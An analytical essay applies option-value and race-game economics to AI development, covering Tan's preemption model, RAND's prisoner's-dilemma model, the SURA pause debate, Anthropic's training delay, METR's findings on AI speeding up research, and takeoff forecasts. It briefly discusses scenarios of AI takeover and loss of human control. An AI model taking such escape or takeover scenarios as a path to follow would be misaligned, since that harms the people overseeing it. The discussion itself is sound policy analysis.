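Unlike the result of a consultation, which comes on one day, much information about AI comes gradually, through new models, test results and policy changes. Economists have a rule for when to stop waiting in this situation. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) derived it for a project that a firm can build once and cannot undo.

In their model the firm knows the cost of the project and has an estimate of its benefits. The estimate moves up and down at random, by percentages, as news arrives. Building as soon as the benefits exceed the cost is a mistake, because the estimate might soon fall and the firm could then have avoided a loss. The firm should wait until the benefits exceed the cost by a certain multiple. If the estimate has no tendency to rise or fall on average, the multiple is *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the solution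 greater than 1 of

½*s*²*k*(*k* − 1) = *r* + *c*.

Here *s* is the volatility of the estimate, roughly how much it moves in a typical year. The discount rate *r* measures how much less a benefit is worth if it comes a year later, and *c* is the yearly rate at which the opportunity may suddenly disappear. McDonald and Siegel found that a random ending of this kind has exactly the same effect as a higher discount rate, so the two are added together.

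With a volatility of 0.2, about that of the stock market, a discount rate of 0.04 and no risk of the opportunity closing, *k* and the multiple are both 2, so the firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The published version, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), likewise concluded that a multiple of two is right for reasonable figures. *Investment under Uncertainty*, by Dixit and Pindyck, later used this kind of reasoning as the basis for a book on when firms should invest. A risk of closing lowers the multiple as follows.

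| Yearly closing rate | Median time until the chance ends | Benefits needed for each $1 of cost | Value of a chance that only breaks even today, for each $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never ends | $2.00 | 25 cents |
| 0.1 | 7 years | $1.46 | 14 cents |
| 0.5 | 17 months | $1.21 | 7 cents |
| 2 | 4 months | $1.10 | 4 cents |
| 10 | 25 days | $1.05 | 2 cents |

As the closing rate rises, the required benefits approach the cost but never fall below it. In the limit, the rule becomes "act if the expected value is positive". An actor with almost no time left can therefore ignore the value of waiting, but still needs good reason to think that acting would do more good than harm. People who argue that they must act because this is their last chance overlook that requirement.

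The multiples fall quickly partly because the example assumes slow learning. If the estimate had a volatility of 1, so that a year of news could easily double it or cut it by more than half, the multiple at a closing rate of 2 would be 1.63 instead of 1.10. The multiple depends on how fast the actor learns compared with how fast the window is closing. Someone's view of a drastic AI policy might well change more in a year than a share price does.

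The difference between following the news and asking people who know is larger still. With a median of one year until the chance to act ends and a volatility of 0.2, an actor who waits for news to arrive gradually should act once the expected gain is about 1.2 times the expected harm. If a two-week consultation would settle the question, the same actor should consult first unless the expected gain is more than 38 times the expected harm. A few people's careful answers will rarely settle the question completely, but the comparison shows how much the case for delay depends on what the actor does with the time.

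The rule has limits as a guide to drastic acts. In the model, the cost is known and the benefits can shrink but never become negative, whereas a leak or an act of sabotage may do harm that nobody predicted. The model also has no simple formula for a chance to act that ends on a known date, a case McDonald and Siegel leave out. It also assumes that nobody else changes their plans because the actor is waiting.

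### When waiting is also irreversible

Economists first developed the idea of option value to protect forests and wild rivers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when people are unsure what a wilderness will be worth, the chance that they will regret developing it counts as an extra cost of development. The argument assumes that waiting keeps every option open, so it seems to favor delaying any irreversible act. But a person who fears an imminent takeoff thinks that waiting may close off options too.

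Climate policy has the same difficulty, since the money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the warming that a delay allows may be permanent. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) calls the spending a "sunk cost", which is a reason to wait. He calls the lasting damage that early cuts prevent a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to start early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both, so a policy based on it may start too soon or too late.

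*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) surveys attempts to determine which effect is larger. Charles Kolstad found that only the sunk cost mattered in his model, because temperatures rise slowly enough for governments to make up for a late start by cutting emissions slightly more. Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain also found that the sunk cost mattered much more. Pindyck's own models similarly favored delay, because adopting a policy committed society to a large expense, while waiting a little longer added only a little more pollution.

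None of those results allowed for a catastrophe. According to Pindyck, studies that do can support earlier and stricter action, but only if pollution strongly affects the chance of catastrophe. In a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed, a disaster that may strike at any time reduces everyone's welfare to zero forever. People should pollute less now if the disaster's probability rises steeply as pollution builds up, but more if pollution doesn't affect that probability, because the disaster may strike before they benefit from cutting back. Pindyck concluded that research had not settled whether to cut emissions sharply or wait, and that the models with catastrophes had mostly assumed them rather than found evidence for them.

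The models that favor delay assume that a short wait does little damage. This is reasonable for greenhouse gases, which build up over decades, but someone who expects a sudden takeoff rejects that assumption. The climate results are therefore a poor reason to tell that person to wait. The models that include catastrophes are no better as a reason to act, because they favor early action only when it would change the chance of disaster.

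Pindyck also explains that irreversibility matters only when people might later learn something that makes them want to reverse what they did. If they knew exactly what a wilderness would be worth for the next two hundred years, they could choose between keeping it and building a permanent resort without ever regretting the choice. Likewise, in the break-even formula, an actor who is certain that the act would help has a break-even closing risk of zero and should not wait, however permanent the act.

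For anyone less certain, the formula counts both kinds of permanent loss. The damage from a mistaken act is in *b*, and the loss from missing the window is in *a* and *h*. Someone who has already included human extinction in *a* would count the same loss twice by citing its irreversibility as a further reason to hurry. An opponent of the act would make the same mistake by including its permanent damage in *b* and then demanding an extra margin because the damage was permanent.

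## Whether rivals make waiting worthless

The calculations so far assume the window closes by chance. In a race, it closes because a rival acts, and the rival also worries that someone else will act first. Economists call it preemption when someone acts early because of this worry. If the rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, an actor who waits seems to give up the prize without making anyone safer.

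### How the cost of ruin cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two powers to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and brings the leader a prize worth *V*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. If the other side, the follower, gets no share of the prize, the average payoffs are

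leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The follower suffers the catastrophe even though it has deployed nothing. The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, therefore appears in both payoffs and cancels when a side compares them. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

If the alternative were that *nobody* deployed, a side would deploy only for a much larger prize, with *V* above the break-even threshold of (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Suppose that deploying costs 10 and is 80% likely to be safe. The race threshold is then 12.5 however large the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, while the break-even threshold rises from 37.5 to 262.5 as *D* goes from 100 to 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 100 and *D* is 1,000, leading is worth −130 on average and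 following is worth −200. Each side therefore hurries to deploy, although both would be at zero if neither did.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that does not strike first survives as long as its rival also holds back for fear of retaliation, so a more destructive war makes both sides more reluctant to start one. In the AGI race, holding back gives no such protection. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would persuade both sides that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* does not affect the race threshold.

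Tan's remedies change the payoffs instead. A regulator could make each side post a deposit and forfeit it for deploying an unsafe system. Only the leader risks losing its deposit, so the deposits don't cancel out, and a deposit of 100 would raise the race threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make the leader as careful as someone who counted both sides' losses, and Tan admits nobody could pay that much. Alternatively, the two sides could agree to share the prize. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, promising the loser 49% of the prize would have the same effect as a deposit of twice *D*.

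The sharing result also shows how a race differs from the unilateralist's curse. The risk of being preempted is a reason to hurry only for an actor who thinks it matters who acts. In the curse model, the actors want the same outcome and the act is worth the same whoever performs it, so nobody loses by letting someone else go first. For example, an employee who wants alarming test results published has no reason to publish them before a colleague does.

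### Rivals who each think they are safer

Many people in AI think it matters who deploys first, because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan adds this to the model by letting each side have its own estimate of how safe the two systems are. An actor who expects to be safer than the rival gains an extra *D*(π_self − π_rival) by going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Here a larger catastrophe speeds up the race. If the loss from ruin, *D*, is 1,000, a safety advantage of one percentage point is worth 10, the entire cost of deploying. An actor who believed its advantage was larger would deploy even a system that earned nothing, to keep the rival from deploying first.

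Tan describes this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. But a company that really is safer has a good reason to want to go first, so the curse applies only when companies are mistaken about who is safer. Such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose two companies are equally safe, and each judges the difference between them with an independent error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The chance that at least one believes it is more than one point safer is about 66%. If the loss from ruin were 10,000, believing it was a tenth of a point safer would be enough to make a company race.

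Tan's examples of this reasoning include Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to its competitors, and Dario Amodei, who has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's standards. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says he wants Anthropic to set an example that competition for staff and customers will push other companies to copy. He denies that this strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that setting an example works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

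### What the rival would do if the actor waited

The cancellation depends on what happens if an actor does not deploy. Tan has the rival deploy at that moment, with a system that is just as likely to be safe. Yet he also assumes that safety improves with research time, so a rival that deployed later would deploy something safer. The extension that follows is not in Tan's paper, though it uses his payoffs. If the rival's system would be safe with probability *π′*, the follower's expected loss is (1 − *π′*)*D*, and going first is better only if *V* is above

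(*I* + (*π′* − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

The loss from ruin now affects the decision again, as the table shows for an actor whose own system costs 10 to deploy and is 80% likely to be safe.

| What the rival does if the actor waits | Prize needed to justify going first, if ruin costs 100 | The same, if ruin costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys a system 75% likely to be safe | 6.25 | none |
| Deploys a system 80% likely to be safe (Tan's case) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
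| Deploys a system 85% likely to be safe | 18.75 | 75 |
| Deploys a system 90% likely to be safe | 25 | 137.5 |
| Never deploys | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Small differences in the rival's safety matter a lot when ruin would be very bad. Under Tan's formula for how safety grows, reaching 85% safety takes about 18% more research than reaching 80%. If reaching 80% took two years, reaching 85% would take a little over four months more.

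The rival might also never deploy, because its project fails, a regulator stops it or it is holding back too. If the prize is worth 100 and ruin is a loss of 1,000, an actor facing an equally safe rival should go first only if the chance that the rival will deploy is above 65%. If ruin is a loss of 10,000, that chance must be above 96.5%. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more certain the actor must be that someone else would deploy anyway. More rivals make this more likely. If five rivals each have an independent 30% chance of deploying, there is an 83% chance that at least one will.

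Tan's thresholds also leave out anything the actor might learn by waiting. They come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves the option value of waiting to future research. Suppose a month of testing would show whether the method both sides are using is safe, and the actor could still deploy first afterwards. If the rival would ignore a bad result and deploy anyway, the testing is worthwhile only if the chance of being beaten during that month is below about 3%. If both sides would abandon a method they knew to be unsafe, the limit is 74%. An actor who fears being beaten therefore has a strong reason to show the rival any evidence that the method is unsafe.

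Tan accepts part of this. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, he writes, the leader could ignore the race and use the break-even threshold to decide. But monitoring might also show a lagging side that it was about to lose, and that side might then rush out an unsafe system, much as states have sometimes attacked a rising rival before it grew too strong. He therefore wants monitoring combined with a shared prize.

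An actor's own conduct can also make the rival more likely to deploy. The organization Critch describes, which frightened its neighbours into racing, would have helped make Tan's assumption come true.

### When both sides can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts earlier, before either side has committed to racing. In its model, written for the research organization RAND, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, but a careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

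If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one, a country's average payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Against a rival that accelerates, accelerating too gains 24, and the danger cancels just as it does in Tan's model because the country has to bear it either way. Against a careful rival, accelerating also gains 24 but creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if *c* is above 24, or in general if

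(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

If *c* is only 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing no matter what the other does, but when both race, each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both were careful. If *c* is 30, each country prefers to match the other's choice, and both prefer being careful together to racing together.

Even a stable agreement needs some trust to get started. When *c* is 30, a country should be careful only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will be. When *c* is 100, being 24% sure is enough. A greater shared danger reduces the trust each side needs, so persuading both governments that the danger is real could matter even if they still distrusted each other.

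Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which the rival is expected to keep accelerating. The two models are compatible, since in both, how bad a catastrophe would be does not affect the choice when the rival will race regardless. The disagreement is over whether an actor should assume it has such a rival, which depends on the particular companies and governments involved.

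*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely doom must be for neither side to want to break a mutual pause. It puts the threshold at 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The same formula gives 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a side that trusts the other to pause does not expect to lose. This is Tan's break-even threshold without the cost of deployment. In the suicide region, where Tan's players race to their mutual loss, two players who could trust each other would have no reason to break a pause.

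The post also quotes people who think such trust is impossible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while building a superintelligence may amount to using it, so the victim of a secret project could not retaliate. The post answers that verification is the hard part, which is a large concession because verification has to work before takeoff begins.

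Other work also finds room for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that might push the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, since it could lead to war between great powers or loss of control over the AI. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding the accumulating risk of catastrophe to a model of the race can make cooperation possible.

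An imminent AGI can make cooperation harder or easier, depending on the size of the danger. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If *c* is 10, racing would be the better choice in a single round. With many rounds and a 1% chance of AGI arriving in each, restraint holds as long as a careful country earns 0.14 more per round than it could by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it would have to earn 14 more. But if *c* is 30, a nearer AGI makes restraint easier to sustain, because the danger also comes sooner. The model assumes that both countries have the same beliefs about the danger, and Abraham and colleagues note that real governments may not.

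### Keeping a lead or giving it up

In late 2026, people who agreed that AI was dangerous argued about whether safety-minded companies should stay in such a race. The dispute took its name from Alexander's essay *Against SURA*, where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition in which supporters want worried companies to stop, worried employees to quit and worried countries to ban or restrict AI, even if they expect others to continue.

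If there is no worldwide pause, Alexander's fallback is for the most safety-minded companies to use their lead for safety research and release their system at the last possible moment. Mowshowitz agrees that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would have to come from a fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he disputes the claim that stopping now would wreck the fallback. He thinks extreme forms of stopping might damage it and expects reasonable ones to help, though he is unsure.

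Staying in the race has drawbacks too. It brings the dangerous period closer for everyone, including governments that are not ready, and the lead may be shorter than planned. Suppose a company is six months ahead, and its estimate of when its rivals will catch up has a standard deviation of two months. To keep the chance of being overtaken below 5%, it would have to release its system about 3.3 months before it expected them to catch up. That would leave only 2.7 months for safety work, and a company with a two-month lead and the same uncertainty would have no time for it.

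Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises a related worry about rules that stop a company only when its model becomes dangerous. Such a company is like a driver who heads for a cliff and plans to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover adds that thieves could steal the company's discoveries before it released anything, and its research would then also speed up the rivals it was trying to stay ahead of.

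### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving thinks Alexander is arguing against a weak version of the proposal. Irving defends a conditional pause, which ends if rivals carry on. Under this version, a company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, and perhaps all capabilities research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and offers to adapt the definition as others join.

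A company stands to lose much less if it will resume when others don't follow. Suppose a general pause would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and a six-month lead spent on safety would cut it by four. A company that stops for good gives up the four points, so stopping is worthwhile only if there is at least a 40% chance that others will follow. A company that pauses for six weeks and then resumes loses about a quarter of its lead, which is worth one point if every week of the lead is equally useful. Its pause is worthwhile if there is at least about a 14% chance that others will follow.

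A conditional pause may also be more likely to persuade rivals to pause too. In the table of payoffs above, with *c* at 10, a rival facing a country that will be careful forever gets 60 by being careful and 74 by accelerating, so it accelerates. If the rival knows that the other country will resume racing if it accelerates, its choice is between 60 if both are careful and 50 if both race, so it does better by being careful. The rival could still gain a head start during the pause, so the pause has to be short, or other countries have to be able to detect cheating quickly.

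But Irving thinks companies find conditional promises hard to make, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which he says they tend not to do. For example, if a rival postponed one training run but continued its research, it would be unclear whether it had joined the pause. Irving therefore rejects the idea that companies would agree more readily to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one.

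### The same plan in other hands

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the reasoning behind Alexander's plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls for an American victory. In both, people say that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good ones, so they should build it first. Buterin draws on a principle from Alexander's own earlier essays, which recommended methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Careful argument is such a method and violence isn't, and Buterin thinks racing is like violence in this respect.

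This is a moral objection to what Tan calls the saviour premium. If every company that considers itself the safest speeds up, the mistaken ones speed up too. By staying in the race, a company also gives people outside it a reason to fear its victory. If Buterin is right, a company that stops loses less than Alexander thinks, because its belief that it deserved to win was already doubtful. But if some companies really are much safer, and only they follow Buterin's principle, the least careful companies will win.

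Alexander replied that he too wants a bargain everyone can accept. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply at length. His first choice is a mutual pause, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he does not think the better side should surrender. He writes that he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

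Pace thinks other comparisons fit better. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too. This comparison takes the point of view of an authority strong enough to stop everyone, while Ukraine has to decide what to do when no such authority will help. A government could therefore follow Pace and ban all the racers, even if a company that expected no ban had some reason to follow Alexander.

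The comparison with nuclear weapons has a further weakness. Countries have kept nuclear weapons for decades without using them, but Alexander's plan requires a company to hold back a system close to superintelligence for several months while its rivals catch up and its staff can see what they would gain by releasing it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had completed the largest initial public offering on record less than two weeks earlier, so it had new shareholders who might care about its position relative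 to rivals.

The delay is much milder than the pause Irving describes, because Anthropic continued its research. Amodei still called it "very substantial" in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes. The passage also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

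Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, and reports that in its forecasting model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Postponing a training run holds up one model while other work continues. The group expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's measures, which is to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Based on its forecasting model, the group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

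If the estimate is right and Anthropic's own progress slips by only a few days, the company has gained six weeks of work on security and alignment while losing very little of its lead. That is evidence against the claim that a company in a close race cannot wait at all. But a government that hoped to use the delay to negotiate with China would have gained only two or three days, unless other companies also waited.

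## How near takeoff is, and how much warning there would be

A delay of two or three days matters only if takeoff is close. People who want to act immediately believe that takeoff is close, that it will be quick, and that nobody will learn anything useful beforehand. Each of these beliefs could be true without the others. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 that takeoff is close is much better than the evidence that nobody will learn anything useful before it.

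### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence that takeoff is near comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

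Some of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes and which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released. According to a METR chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, scores on Anthropic's version rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

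The figure also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work may differ.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

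Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her account, a model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and how well the software uses it. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate while the overall pace doubles, software must be improving three times as fast, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Software progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, so that progress follows the square root of their product, tripling software progress with the usual computing power takes nine times as much work.

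Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers have already made the easiest improvements. Anthropic's staff said in an informal poll that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The poll only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, since the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack and METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

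For now, AI is mainly helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### How soon forecasters expect takeoff

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within five days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

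They calculate that AI's own contribution has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its old level, which roughly matches counting 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

They then projected the trend forward. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027 for the superhuman researcher, and extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if it has to match only the 1.7 figure, and a later date if it also has to match a pace of 1.2 in May. The dates agree fairly well, but most of them depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in those data would shift those dates together.

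In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He reports that even Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil is much less alarmed, and in a debate on November 27 he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

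These dates refer to different milestones, but they can serve as rough estimates of when the window closes. Assuming a constant rate, the chance that it closes during a two-week consultation starting in early December 2026 is about 12% if the median is February 2027, 4% if it is July 2027, and 0.4% on Erdil's odds. Someone who is 90% sure that an act would help, and who could lose as much as they could gain, should accept a risk of up to 11% to find out for certain, so the consultation is too long only if the median is February.

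### How long takeoff would last

If takeoff lasts a year, there is time to consult others even after it has begun, provided the act still works by then. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half.

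By August the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update also made very fast takeoffs less likely in the group's model, because the model now accounts for a company having to train a new AI before it benefits from better software.

The forecasts from November 2026 suggest a shorter takeoff. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the second half of 2027 and there is about an even chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028, the two may be only months apart. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, which puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra gets a similar date from what she calls a naive extrapolation.

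A shortage of computing power for experiments, or another bottleneck, could slow the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this part of the argument.

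All these central estimates have takeoff lasting months or longer. That is easily enough time for a round of phone calls, and it might be enough for a few weeks of discussion. But the time in which people can still affect the outcome could be much shorter than the whole takeoff. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome from the later point when AIs are visibly in charge. People might pass the first point without noticing, while they are still arguing about whether takeoff has started.

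### What past forecasts are worth

Predictions of imminent takeoff have failed before. In a 2022 post about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own small team might build an AI with superhuman abilities by around 2008 or 2010. These early misses by one person show that someone can be sure enough of a wrong date to plan a career around it, but they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

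AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five out of twelve. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a small sample, and because the site selects the most prominent predictions, it probably includes some of the rashest.

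Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027.

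Company leaders were a little too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If a chief executive announces that takeoff is six months away, the closing risk of a two-week consultation is between about 2% and 5% under this rule.

The misses in Todd's scoring were not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Many forecasters, including Todd, assumed that it would partly fade, and that one wrong guess produced many wrong predictions. The scoring is a good reason to bring forward a takeoff date based on the old trend. The AI Futures Project's November dates are already based on the new trend, so bringing them forward again would count the same evidence twice.

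How well people forecast benchmarks may also be a poor guide to how well they forecast takeoff. AI learned mathematics far faster than most people expected, but they were right that it would have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Nobody has a record of predicting takeoffs, because none has happened.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The three share a model and most of their evidence, yet their dates differed by more than two years. That is a reason not to base an irreversible act on any one of these dates, though all the recent changes have been towards earlier ones.

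### Whether the warning reached outsiders

Some signs of the acceleration were public long before METR reported it, but many people did not believe them. *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, discusses a company's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. According to the card, heavy users of the model thought it had doubled their speed. One reader did not believe this, because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

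That doubt was reasonable, but more evidence followed. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 put the speed-up in coding at about four times. Six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast. Yet according to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks people should have believed the companies months earlier.

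This partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that people will explain away every sign until it is too late. But the same people changed their minds within days once evaluators they trusted had looked at the data. They were waiting for a credible source and got one while there was probably still time to act.

It is harder to tell whether the warning changed any important decisions. Amodei had already called in September for the industry to slow down. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 25 days after METR's assessment came out, but said no particular incident had prompted it.

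Public information can also lag behind what a company knows. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a figure above 2 described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but suggests that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

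METR published that review on November 5, about sixteen weeks after the date of the models. If, in July, the median date for the window to close had been three months away, a warning published sixteen weeks later would have had a 57% chance of arriving too late.

Outside reviewers can still find a weak argument before events expose it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the published evidence inadequate. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation. METR published this review in May, six months before it reported such a speed-up.

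People who see only released models have a harder time judging the pace of progress. Epoch AI reported in September that the best public score on its index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. Mowshowitz thinks that before then, an observer could have seen steady progress with one jump, at Claude Mythos. The change in pace became clear only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

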